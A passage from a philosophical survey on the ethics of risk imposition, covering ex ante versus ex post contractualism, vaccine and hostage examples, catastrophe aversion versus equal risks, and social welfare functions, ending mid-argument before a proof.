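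Imposing a pure risk on someone may be wrong even if the risk is not a harm. Rowe thinks that Beth can wrong Adam without harming him, and an official who denies Bob a chance may likewise wrong him even if the chance would have done him no good. Whether risk is a harm matters most for compensation, because the law of negligence generally gives people no claim unless they have suffered harm. If exposure to risk is a harm, many more people might be owed compensation, including those whom a dangerous policy leaves unhurt. If it isn't, Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, sees no basis for liability for risks defined by statistical frequencies, at least where the law requires harm. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, would abolish that requirement, so that people could sue over a foreseeable and unreasonable risk even if it never injured them.

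## Should a risk be judged by people's prospects or by how they end up?

If we adopt a risky policy, we may have to justify it to the people it puts at risk. Before the policy takes effect, each of them can complain only about a chance of harm, but later a few can complain about the harm itself. If only chances count, a policy that is a good bet for everyone is easy to justify. But if we must also justify it to the people it will in fact harm, we may be unable to, even though nobody yet knows who they are.

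Contractualists have debated this question at length, because they hold that an act is wrong if we could not justify it to each person it affects. T. M. Scanlon set out the theory in 1998. To judge whether an act is justifiable, we compare people's complaints one at a time and never add them together. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* retells one of Scanlon's examples. During the World Cup final, a technician gets caught on exposed wires that give him painful shocks, and we can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for ten minutes. A utilitarian would leave him there if enough people were watching, but a contractualist would free him because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

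In that example we know who will lose what. When we don't, contractualists disagree about how to measure complaints. Ex ante contractualists measure a complaint about a risk by taking the complaint about the harm itself and discounting it by how unlikely the harm is. Ex post contractualists count the complaint of whoever ends up worst affected in full, even if we can't yet tell who that will be.

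### A vaccine for a million children

Johann Frick defends the ex ante version in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Rüger criticises the theory in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) and gives a fuller version of Frick's vaccine example. In this version, a virus will kill the million children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
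|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy and 1,000 known children die | Certain death | Death |

Contractualists of both kinds prefer Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3, because a paralysed leg grounds a much weaker complaint than death does. They disagree about Vaccine 2. We should expect about 1,000 children to die if it is used, and the chance that every child survives is 0.999 to the power of a million, or less than one in 10⁴³⁴. An ex post contractualist therefore treats Vaccine 2 much like Vaccine 3 and chooses Vaccine 1, while Frick chooses Vaccine 2.

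His main argument considers one child at a time. Suppose full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8, and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about this child would choose Vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. If we choose Vaccine 2, we can tell each child, whatever happens, that we did what was best for her given what we knew, which we couldn't tell any of them if we chose Vaccine 1. Rüger rejects the argument but calls it "very seductive".

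Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues similarly for a more general conclusion. It is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and many such acts can add up to an act that affects a group. So it is also fine to do what is best in expectation for everyone in a group, although egalitarians, prioritarians and others sometimes refuse to do it.

This is awkward for the ex post view. A doctor with a single patient should surely use Vaccine 2. But the chance that at least one patient dies rises to about 10 per cent after 100 patients, 63 per cent after 1,000 and over 99 per cent after 5,000. If the near certainty of a death makes it wrong for a health ministry to use Vaccine 2, it is hard to say at which patient the doctors should have stopped, since every patient had the same reason to want it.

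The same difficulty arises in ordinary life. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles that do not allow harms to be added up would rule out all action if we extended them to everyday conduct that puts others at some risk. Discounting complaints by the probability of harm is one way to avoid this, at least for activities that leave everyone better off in expectation.

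But Frick's justification may not satisfy a family whose child dies. They might accept that Vaccine 2 was the best bet and still think society owes them something. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If the victims' only complaint is that they were exposed to a small risk, the benefits of the practice already justify that risk.

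### What would we choose if we knew?

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that a good bet for everyone can still be the wrong choice. Adam and Bill, both aged ten, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa gives them medicine. There are two medicines, and she has to give both boys the same one. The safe medicine will leave both with considerably impaired sight. The risky medicine will give one boy full sight and leave the other severely impaired, and each boy is equally likely to be the one with full sight. Full sight is worth 1, considerable impairment 0.8 and severe impairment 0.65.

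| Medicine | Child | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Adam | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| | Bill | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky | Adam | 1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| | Bill | 0.65 | 1 | 0.825 |

The risky medicine is better for each boy in expectation, so ex ante Pareto favours it. But if Teresa learned that state 1 was true, she would be choosing between 0.8 for each boy and 1 for Adam with 0.65 for Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that she cares enough about the worse off to choose the safe medicine, although its total is 0.05 lower. In state 2 she would make the same choice for Adam's sake. She doesn't know which state is true, but she knows what she would choose in either, so they conclude that she should choose the safe medicine now. The general rule, which they call the Principle of Full Information, is a form of state dominance.

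Teresa might protest that she would be choosing the risky medicine for each boy's sake, and that either boy's guardian would approve. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that a guardian would approve only out of ignorance. If Teresa knew that the medicine would favour Adam, she couldn't defend it to Bill by pointing out that his guardian still thought the odds were even. Nor could she if she had chosen not to find out when she easily could have. A fully informed guardian would represent each boy better. Teresa can't consult such guardians, but she knows that one of the two would object.

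They tentatively extend this to adults. If Adam and Bill were adults and both asked for the risky medicine, Teresa could still refuse, because the medicine is hers to give and neither man knows what is really in his interest. This is harder to accept because the two men would know as much as she does, and she would be overruling both for the sake of one who disagreed with her at the time.

The argument also applies to breast cancer screening. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force judged that for each woman in her forties, apart from those at unusually high risk, the expected harms of routine screening modestly outweighed the expected benefits. It recommended against routine screening, even though screening would have considerably helped the few women with undiagnosed cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting for a patient shouldn't advise her to take a bad bet. But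 they think that officials are also responsible for how health is distributed. Officials might therefore spend money to reduce false alarms until screening was no longer a bad bet, even if the money came from services that offered every woman a slightly larger expected benefit.

The argument works only if Teresa can be sure that there will be a loser. If Adam were her only patient, she would prefer the risky medicine in state 1 and the safe one in state 2, so the principle would not apply. The principle also would not apply if the boys were certain to share the same fate. Strictly, it does not apply to Vaccine 2 either, because there is a tiny chance that every child will survive, which would make Vaccine 2 the better choice. An ex post contractualist needs a further rule for such cases. Rüger suggests considering how likely it is that enough people will die to outweigh the complaints on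 the other side.

Frick answers this kind of reasoning by distinguishing cases in which "we know that someone will die" from cases in which "there is someone whom we know will die". Under Vaccine 3, a thousand particular children can object to certain death, whereas under Vaccine 2 no child can object to more than a 0.1 per cent risk. On this view, nobody now has the complaint that somebody would have if we knew more. Frick accuses ex post contractualists of secretly aggregating, because they treat small risks to many people, each of whom dies in a different possible world, as one person's certain death.

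This doesn't refute the Principle of Full Information, because Teresa can agree that neither boy has a strong complaint yet and still see that she would regret choosing the risky medicine as soon as she learned which boy had lost. The remaining dispute is whether she owes each boy the best available prospects or an outcome that she could defend to the boy who loses.

She might be able to defend the risky outcome if equal chances have lasting value, which Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave open. In that case, we can count the loser's chance as part of his outcome, as Broome does, and the unfairness of that outcome may be small enough for her to choose the risky medicine in either state.

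### Gains and losses within one life

Both sides appeal to the separateness of persons, the idea that one person's gain doesn't make up for another person's loss in the way it might make up for a loss of her own. John Rawls and others used this idea against utilitarianism, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve used it in 2009 against prioritarianism. Suppose a person can have a well-being of 4 for certain or an even chance of 9 or 0. The gamble is better for her because its expected well-being is 4.5. But a prioritarian who takes square roots of final well-being scores the gamble at ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 and the safe option at 2, and so refuses the gamble on her behalf. Nobody else is involved, so the refusal can't be for the sake of anyone worse off than she is.

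Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, develop the argument with two more children, Albert and Bob, each with sight worth 0.8 to him. A stranger can keep things as they are or let nature take its course. In one case, letting nature take its course means a gamble for Albert and no change for Bob. In the other, it means a chance of a gain for Bob and a risk of a loss for Albert. If the possible loss is 0.15, the results of letting nature take its course are as follows.

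| Case | Child | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert has both the chance and the risk | Albert | 1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| | Bob | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bob has the chance and Albert the risk | Albert | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.725 |
| | Bob | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

When both the possible gain and the possible loss are Albert's, the stranger can tell him that she let the gamble happen for his sake. When the possible gain is Bob's, she can only tell Albert that she risked his sight for Bob's sake, which is a much weaker justification. Yet the two cases contain the same numbers in each state: 1 and 0.8 in state 1, and 0.8 and 0.65 in state 2. Anyone who looks only at the final pattern, without asking who would have had what, must therefore treat the cases alike, including utilitarians, prioritarians who look at outcomes, and egalitarians who care only about unequal outcomes.

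Egalitarians can tell the cases apart if they also care about chances. Albert has a 50 per cent chance of ending up worse off than Bob in the first case and a 100 per cent chance in the second. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey also sketch a view on which inequality isn't bad in itself, but a person's claim is stronger the more he stands to gain and the worse off he is relative to others. Neither view commits us to ex ante Pareto. We can care that the risky medicine is a good bet for both Adam and Bill, and also that it is certain to leave one of them much worse off than the other.

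Rüger thinks that Frick's own theory disregards the separateness of persons. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. We must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with scars that reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will save her. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, the hostages all have the same prospects. Each has an expected well-being of 25/26 × 10 = 9.62 if one hostage dies, and 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52 if 25 are scarred. An ex ante contractualist should therefore let the villain kill the hidden hostage.

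The killing improves every hostage's prospects if more than 20 others would otherwise get scars, and a utilitarian would approve of it at the same point. Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating", and he can add that every hostage would vote for it. Rüger replies that the hidden hostage will lose everything, while nobody will suffer 25 scars.

In another of Frick's cases, the ex ante view has the opposite problem. Jones is trapped in a mine. We can spend money on rescuing him or on safety work that would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent for each of 100 other miners. The safety work would save two lives on average, but no other miner has a complaint as strong as Jones's, so Frick would rescue Jones. With 1,000 other miners, the work would save 20 lives on average, but the individual complaints would be no stronger. Frick accepts that if enough miners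 were at risk, we should let Jones die, and that contractualists need other moral principles to explain why. Rüger objects that an ex post contractualist could appeal to the same principles whenever her own theory gave the wrong answer.

The case resembles many choices between treatment and prevention. Rethink Priorities argue on ex ante grounds for giving to a mosquito-net charity rather than to work that makes human extinction slightly less likely, because that work barely changes any one person's prospects. John (2014) finds in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many cases of prevention but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

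### Policies in stages

Hare's argument combines small acts into a large policy, but the ex ante view is less secure when we divide a policy into stages and people learn something between them. In Rüger's variant of Vaccine 3, a genetic test has shown that the vaccine will fail exactly 1,000 children, but a computer fault has erased their names. As far as anyone can tell, each child has a 0.1 per cent risk of death, so Frick should prefer this vaccine to Vaccine 1. Now suppose that engineers recover the list just before the injections begin. The 1,000 children can now object to certain death, and Frick would have to switch to Vaccine 1, although the same vaccine would still fail the same children. Rüger thinks that recovering the list should make no difference.

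Sometimes carrying out a policy reveals who will lose. Imagine that researchers can make a perfect vaccine only by carrying out a fatal experiment on 1,000 children chosen by lot. Before the draw, every child has the same prospect as under Vaccine 2. Most people would think the experiment monstrous. An ex ante contractualist can rule it out by requiring each stage of a policy to be justifiable to everyone when that stage begins. After the draw, the chosen children face certain death, so the experiment fails this test. Vaccine 2 passes because each child faces only a 0.1 per cent risk when she is injected. Epstein and Segal's remedy for endless coin tossing, which was to calculate everyone's chances as they stood at an earlier time, would allow the experiment.

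If we judge each stage separately, though, whether we may use Rüger's vaccine still depends on the recovered list. The ex ante contractualist must either accept this or explain why some information about the victims should change our decision and other information shouldn't.

### Who is the person at risk?

A person may have more than one prospect even at a single moment. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that people's prospects can depend on how we describe those people. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, a doctor, Penelope, is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, and has one dose of medicine. She hears that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will be late, but she doesn't know which surname belongs to which patient. A full dose is worth 10 to either patient, half a dose 4, and no dose 0.

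| Policy | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the dose to whoever arrives first | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Giving the dose to the first arrival is better for everyone if Penelope thinks of her two patients by their first names, but much worse for one of them if she thinks of the same two women by their surnames.

Any uncertainty creates such a conflict. In Coin, Ann and Bob each have a half chance of living, but "the person who will win the toss" is certain to live and "the person who will lose it" is certain to die. Under these descriptions, Coin looks just like Named. We can likewise think of a child by name or as "the person who will draw the short straw". Frick considers each child by name, while an ex post contractualist in effect considers the children as "those whom the vaccine will fail". Frick's distinction between knowing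 that someone will die and knowing of someone that she will die therefore depends on which descriptions we allow.

The natural reply is that Ann's name picks out the same person however the coin lands, while "the loser" doesn't. Mahtani answers that a name can also pick out different people in different possibilities when we are uncertain who bears it. Someone who doesn't know that George Orwell was Eric Blair must allow for possibilities in which the two names belong to different people, so at least one of them doesn't pick out the same person in every possibility she considers. We also can't dismiss a description just because it seems contrived. An acquaintance who has seen how the coin landed might show us photographs of the loser and tell us about them, until we knew far more about "the loser" than about Ann or Bob.

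Ex ante Pareto would become a form of utilitarianism if a policy counted as better for everyone whenever it gave everyone a better prospect under at least one set of descriptions. Suppose that six people will have well-being levels of 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and that someone has rolled a die out of sight. We can use the die to define six new descriptions, each equally likely to fit any of the six people, so the expected well-being under each description is 2. In this way, almost any policy with a larger total would count as better for everyone.

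Mahtani therefore prefers to require that the policy be better under every set of descriptions. This much weaker principle still applies when everyone is in the same position, as in Together, but it no longer favours the risky medicine over the safe one, because the boy who will lose gets 0.65 instead of 0.8. It therefore doesn't conflict with the Principle of Full Information, and Frick can no longer claim that Vaccine 2 is better for every child.

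But the stricter rule also affects cases in which only one person is at risk. When Albert has both the chance and the risk, the child who will end up better off gets 1 or 0.8, an average of 0.9, and the child who will end up worse off gets 0.8 or 0.65, an average of 0.725. Bob and Albert have these same prospects, respectively, when Bob has the chance and Albert has the risk. Under these descriptions, letting Albert gamble for his own sake looks the same as risking his sight for Bob's sake. Anyone who thinks the two are different has to give priority to descriptions that follow one child through both states, even if it is hard to say in general which descriptions do that.

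## Does it matter whether people are harmed together or separately?

Under Vaccine 2, each of a million children has a 0.1 per cent risk of death, independently of the others, so the number of deaths will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. Now suppose the vaccine itself is harmless, but the whole supply comes from a single batch, which has a 0.1 per cent chance of fatal contamination. Each child's risk is the same as before, and so is the expected number of deaths. But there is now a 0.1 per cent chance that every child will die and a 99.9 per cent chance that none will.

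Anyone who looks only at each child's prospects must treat the two vaccines as equally good. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call this catastrophe neutrality, and point out that it holds for utilitarianism, standard cost-benefit analysis, and every rule that judges people by their chances. For a given expected number of deaths, a catastrophe-averse person would prefer scattered deaths, while a catastrophe-accepting person would prefer the small chance of losing everyone.

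### Why equal outcomes favour a shared fate

People who care about equal outcomes prefer Together to Coin, because in Coin one person always lives while the other dies. Fleurbaey supports this preference with an argument about money. A 1/n chance that n people all gain $10 seems fairer than a certain $10 for one of them. By symmetry, a 1/n risk that all n lose $10 is better than a certain $10 loss for one. Dying early is a bigger loss, but Fleurbaey thinks the same judgement should presumably apply, and that the common fear of large death tolls may rest on an illusion.

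The economist Thomas Schelling reached a similar conclusion about a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they fly separately, one of them will die and three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a one in four chance that all of them will die, and otherwise nobody will. Schelling thought society should encourage them to fly together. But his reason was the survivors' grief, which a utilitarian can count as a harm along with the deaths.

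Bovens (2014) reports in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects* that the economists Chew and Sagi also rank Together above Coin, and Coin above Named. They have in mind a mother like Machina's who wants to prevent envy between her children. Preventing envy is a good reason for this ranking when the children are competing for a treat, but a weaker one when the loser dies.

The preference for a shared fate can be strong enough to favour a policy that kills more people on average. Suppose that living counts as 1 and dying as 0, and that we value an outcome by averaging the square roots of people's well-being and squaring the result. Bovens uses this rule elsewhere as an example of moderate aversion to inequality. A policy that is certain to kill one person in a group of 100 is worth 0.99², or 0.9801. A policy that kills all 100 with probability q, and otherwise nobody, is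 worth 1 − q. The rule therefore prefers the second policy whenever q is below 1.99 per cent, even when that policy kills almost two people on average instead of one.

### Keeney's conflict

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that a preference for equal risks conflicts with aversion to catastrophe. Suppose we judge policies by the expected value of u, where u(k) is the value of an outcome with k deaths. Ann and Bob face independent risks of death, p₁ and p₂ respectively.

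| Deaths | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1 − p₁ − p₂ + p₁p₂ |
| One | p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂ |
| Two | p₁p₂ |

Multiplying each probability by the value of the outcome and collecting terms gives

(1 − p₁ − p₂)u(0) + (p₁ + p₂)u(1) + p₁p₂[u(0) + u(2) − 2u(1)].

If we hold the sum of the risks fixed, only the last term can change. The product p₁p₂ is greatest when the risks are equal, so the rule favours equal risks exactly when the expression in square brackets is positive. It is positive when an even gamble between no deaths and two deaths is better than one death for certain. A catastrophe-averse person prefers one certain death to the gamble, so for her the expression is negative and she should want the risks to be as unequal as possible.

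Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, give an example in which one person's risk is ¾ and the other's is ¼. Equalising the risks at ½ keeps the expected number of deaths at one, but raises the chance of two deaths and the chance of no deaths from 3/16 to 4/16 each. If one death counts as −1 and two as −1.8, equalising improves the expected value from −0.9625 to −0.95. If two deaths count as −2.5, equalising lowers it from about −1.09 to −1.125, and the best policy is to make one person's death certain and keep the other perfectly safe, which scores −1.

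Unequal risks make the number of deaths easier to predict. Bernard and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises in groups of any size, as long as people's risks are independent of each other before and after we move some risk from a more exposed person to a less exposed one.

### What the number of deaths leaves out

Broome (1982), in *Equity in Risk Bearing*, objects that a utility function of this kind can't represent a concern for fairness, and that Keeney's conclusion about gambling with lives is therefore invalid. Sarin (1983), in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, restates the objection using two prospects that match Named and Coin. Any function of the number of deaths assigns the same value to both.

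Keeney's rule does rank separate coins above Named when the bracketed expression is positive, but it does so because the number of deaths varies. It gives no separate weight to Bob's new chance. It also ranks Together above separate coins, although Ann's and Bob's chances are equal in both. Someone who cares about equal chances can therefore reject the rule and need not favor catastrophes.

Later writers separated the concerns that Keeney's function had combined. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, examined six axioms about how to distribute a given total risk between two people and worked out which are compatible, with and without expected utility theory. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguished the fairness of the process from the fairness of the resulting deaths. Sarin gave each concern its own score. In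 his example, D is the weight on avoiding deaths, O the weight on equal outcomes, and C the weight on equal chances. Two deaths count four times as much as one in the score for avoiding deaths.

| Prospect | Deaths | Equal outcomes | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | −¼D | 0 | −C |
| Coin | −¼D | 0 | 0 |
| Separate coins | −⅜D | +½O | 0 |
| Together | −½D | +O | 0 |

Coin is better than Named whenever equal chances have any weight. Together is the best of the four if O is more than a quarter of D, and Coin is the best if O is less. A person can therefore value equal chances and be averse to catastrophe without contradiction, and she will then like Coin best. She still faces a trade-off if her only options are Named and separate coins.

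### When risks are correlated

Coin avoids Keeney's conflict because it equalises the risks and also makes them negatively correlated. Bernard and colleagues give the general formula for the chance that both people die, where ρ is the correlation between their risks:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

When each person's risk of harm is ½, the probability that both are harmed is (1 + ρ)/4, where ρ is the correlation between the two harms. This probability rises from 0 in Coin (ρ = −1) to ½ in Together (ρ = 1).

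Now suppose Ann's risk of death is ½, Bob's is ¼, and the two are independent, so both die with probability ⅛. If a policy gives each of them a risk of ⅜ and the risks remain independent, both dying becomes slightly more likely. If the policy also lowers the correlation between their deaths to below −1/15, it makes their chances more equal and both dying less likely. A policy can also even out risks while making people more likely to be harmed together. Better navigation systems in cars might even out the risks of good and bad drivers, but one software fault could then crash all the cars on the same day.

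With three people, a regulator who checks only the correlation between each pair can miss a change in the chance that all three die. In another of Bernard and colleagues' examples, three people face risks of ¾, ¼ and ½, no two of the risks are correlated, and all three people die with probability ⅛. After the first two risks are equalised at ½, each pair is still uncorrelated, but the probability that all three die is zero.

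Bovens compares three-person food-safety cases, each with one expected death. With correlated risk, everyone dies in one of the three equally likely states. With anti-correlated risk, a different person dies in each state. With focused risk, the same person dies in all of them. A fourth option, regulation, keeps everyone alive, but its costs reduce each person's well-being from 1 to ⅔. A utilitarian would rank all four equally. An official with one further concern would rank them as follows.

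| Concern | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Unequal outcomes | Regulation = correlated > anti-correlated = focused |
| Catastrophe | Regulation = anti-correlated = focused > correlated |
| Unequal expectations | Regulation = anti-correlated = correlated > focused |
| Risk to individuals | Regulation = focused > anti-correlated = correlated |

No option ranks above regulation, so the other differences matter when a government can't afford to regulate everything. The last row looks perverse, because focused risk does well there only because the doomed person faces no uncertainty. Bovens finds this ludicrous for food safety but defends the ranking in other cases. If base-jumping and city cycling kill the same number of people, he would spend the safety budget on the cyclists, because base-jumpers choose to run high risks. That reason seems to be more about responsibility than uncertainty.

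Bovens thinks the choice between correlated and anti-correlated risk depends on what people stand to lose. If they might die, an official may care most about avoiding a catastrophe. If they might face ruinous medical bills, she may care more about inequality. Fleurbaey argues from $10 to a human life without allowing for this difference, so he needs some reason to think that many deaths at once do no special damage.

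### Is a catastrophe worse than scattered deaths?

Losing many people at once can do damage that losing them separately would not. A town that loses a few residents each year can replace its teachers and doctors, but a town that loses most of its residents in a day may not survive as a community. Institutions also depend on not losing certain people together. Rheinberger and Treich mention that the US President and Vice President don't travel together. If each flight has a probability p of crashing, separate flights reduce the chance of losing both leaders from p to p², although they make it more likely that at least one will die.

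Deaths can also prevent future lives. Fleurbaey supposes that one death prevents q descendants from existing, while n deaths prevent far more than q × n, perhaps because n is the whole population and humanity dies out. It may then be reasonable to prefer one certain death to a 1/n risk of n deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three environmental problems, each with an expected toll of 200 deaths: a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths, a 50% chance of 400, and 200 for certain. He would give priority to the first, because he thinks 200 million deaths are much more than a million times as bad as 200.

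These reasons show that a large catastrophe does further harm, not that simultaneous deaths are worse in themselves. A utilitarian who counts that harm can agree with Sunstein. The reasons also give little reason to think that 25 deaths in one train crash are worse than 25 deaths in separate accidents. Fleurbaey considers a different defence, on which we stop worrying about inequality when losses are very large and only try to keep the number of victims low. This allows catastrophe aversion but doesn't require it, since the expected number of victims is the same whether people die together or separately.

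Surveys provide limited support for catastrophe aversion. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, three point to aversion, and three are mixed. In a 1995 study of the London Underground, 20 per cent of respondents thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents worse. In an earlier survey, 100 of 118 people would rather sacrifice one unidentified person than expose 100 people to independent risks of death of 1 in 100 each. But when other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

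Some of this evidence may reflect a preference for equal chances rather than an attitude to catastrophe. In one study, 53 participants decided how to allocate a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Sharing it equally would give each islander an independent 10 per cent risk of death, while giving it all to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5 per cent risk and the southerners with 15 per cent. All but one participant shared it equally. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, because equal risks make the possible death tolls more spread out. But participants' answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly. Broome's objection to Keeney also applies to Rheinberger and Treich's inference.

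The Underground study doesn't have this problem, but people may also dislike repeated accidents because they hold officials responsible for them. Participants in a road safety study said that officials should answer for many small accidents but saw rare large ones as random. Most of the surveys also concern fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they reveal little about attitudes to disasters that could destroy a society.

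Some European regulators limit how often accidents with a given death toll may happen. If an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer, the rule is catastrophe-averse. Rheinberger and Treich say that such limits lack a good theoretical basis.

### If everyone dies

Sarin measures inequality in outcomes by counting the pairs of people in which one fares worse than the other. In a group of 100, one death creates 99 such pairs and 50 deaths create 2,500. Each further death lowers the count, which is back to 99 with 99 deaths and zero with 100, the same as with no deaths. An egalitarian can still say that the hundredth death makes things worse, because someone has lost her life, but cannot say that it makes things less equal.

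If a policy will kill either everyone or no one, people also have equal chances of death. Fleurbaey accepts that when everyone is certain to end up equally well off, we should judge a policy by their shared expected utility. Suppose everyone now has a utility of 1, and a policy has a 99 per cent chance of raising it to 1.02 and a 1 per cent chance of killing them all. Everyone's expected utility under the policy is 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, so the policy is better for each person in expectation. Fleurbaey's rule and the ex ante egalitarian formula both favour it, however much weight they give to equality.

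The objection that the policy might prevent all future generations from existing isn't a complaint about inequality among the people alive now. Egalitarians who oppose such a risk, including the risk of an AI catastrophe that nobody survives, have to point to inequality in who gains if the policy succeeds or in how much each person loses by dying.

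## Can one rule value both equal chances and equal outcomes?

Someone may think that Together is better than Coin, because nobody ends up worse off than anyone else, and that Coin is better than Named, because it gives Bob a chance. Broome's theory of fairness gives this order, and so do Sarin's scores if they give equal outcomes enough weight. But Sarin's scores cover only deaths. To compare policies that make lives better or worse by any amount, we need a social welfare function that gives weight to both equal chances and equal outcomes. Economists have proposed several, but have proved that any such function must violate some principle that seemed harmless.

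### Scoring the three prospects

Most of these rules use the equally distributed equivalent, e, now measured in well-being instead of money. For two people with well-being x and y, one version is

e(x, y) = ((√x + √y) ÷ 2)².

If Ann lives and Bob dies, e(1, 0) = (½)² = 0.25, so this outcome is as good as each of them having a quarter of a full life. When two people have the same level, e equals that level, so e(1, 1) = 1 and e(½, ½) = ½.

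An ex ante rule applies e to people's expected utilities. An ex post rule applies e to the outcome on heads and the outcome on tails, then averages the two results. A hybrid rule averages the ex ante and ex post scores, here with equal weights.

| Rule | Named | Coin | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (average) | (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5 | (½ + ½) ÷ 2 = 0.5 | (½ + ½) ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
| Ex ante | e(1, 0) = 0.25 | e(½, ½) = 0.5 | e(½, ½) = 0.5 |
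| Ex post | ½e(1, 0) + ½e(1, 0) = 0.25 | ½e(1, 0) + ½e(0, 1) = 0.25 | ½e(1, 1) + ½e(0, 0) = 0.5 |
| Equal mix | ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.25 | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.375 | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5 |

Only the hybrid puts the three prospects in the order we started with. The squaring matters for the ex post scores, because a prioritarian who just adds up square roots in each state ranks all three equally.

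Each family contains other formulas. Epstein and Segal use a quadratic ex ante rule, which can include products of people's expected utilities. One example is EU₁ + EU₂ + EU₁ × EU₂. It scores Coin and Together higher (1.25 each) than Named (1), because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal.

Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, average the Gini index of expected incomes with the expected Gini index of actual incomes. The Gini index is a common measure of income inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income. We can turn the index into a welfare score by multiplying average income by one minus the index. With two people, the score gives a weight of ¾ to the poorer and ¼ to the richer. The outcome (1, 0) then scores 0.25 again, so the last three rows of the table stay the same. Chew and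 Sagi (2012), in *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations*, reach a similar ranking by adding a quadratic term for the correlation between people's fortunes.

### Looking only at chances, or only at outcomes

The ex ante rule breaks state dominance, which Fleurbaey illustrates with climate change. Suppose climate change will either help people at extreme latitudes and harm those at low latitudes, or do the reverse, and that both distributions would be much worse than today's. If nobody's expected utility falls, an ex ante egalitarian considers the change harmless, even though she knows she will consider either result a catastrophe.

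The ex ante rule can also be inconsistent over time, as in Machina's example of a mother whose son demands a second toss. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, shows that this is hard to avoid, because a rule that always picks a Pareto-optimal option and makes the same choices whether we evaluate before or after the uncertainty is resolved must be utilitarian.

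Ex post rules keep state dominance but break ex ante Pareto. *Inequality and Uncertainty* describes two equally well-off people, Janet and John. One policy adds 900 units of well-being to one of them, chosen by a fair coin, and another adds 400 to each. The first policy is better for both in expectation, since ½ × 900 = 450. But if both start from zero, e(900, 0) = 225, which is less than 400, so the ex post rule favours the second.

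Adler and Sanchirico prove in that article that every ex post rule with some concern for equality must conflict with ex ante Pareto in some cases. For example, if two people have equal chances of being the one who gets 900 while the other gets nothing, each has an expectation of 450. A rule that is at all averse to inequality ranks this lottery below a sure 450 for each, because one person is certain to end up with nothing. It therefore also ranks the lottery below some sure amount less than 450 for each, although that amount is worse for both people in expectation. Adler and Sanchirico accept this conflict and still recommend the ex post approach.

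Some ex post rules break ex ante Pareto more often than others. The prioritarian who chose 4 for certain over an even chance of 9 or 0 on behalf of one person makes the same choice when everyone would share the gamble. Fleurbaey finds this hard to justify, since the gamble is better for each person and can't create inequality. The ex post rule in the table accepts the gamble, because the equally distributed equivalent is 9 or 0, which averages 4.5, more than the certain 4.

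Fleurbaey proves that this is no accident. He assumes state dominance, and he also assumes that ex ante Pareto holds in two special cases, when there is no risk and when everyone is certain to share the same fate. The proof has two main steps:

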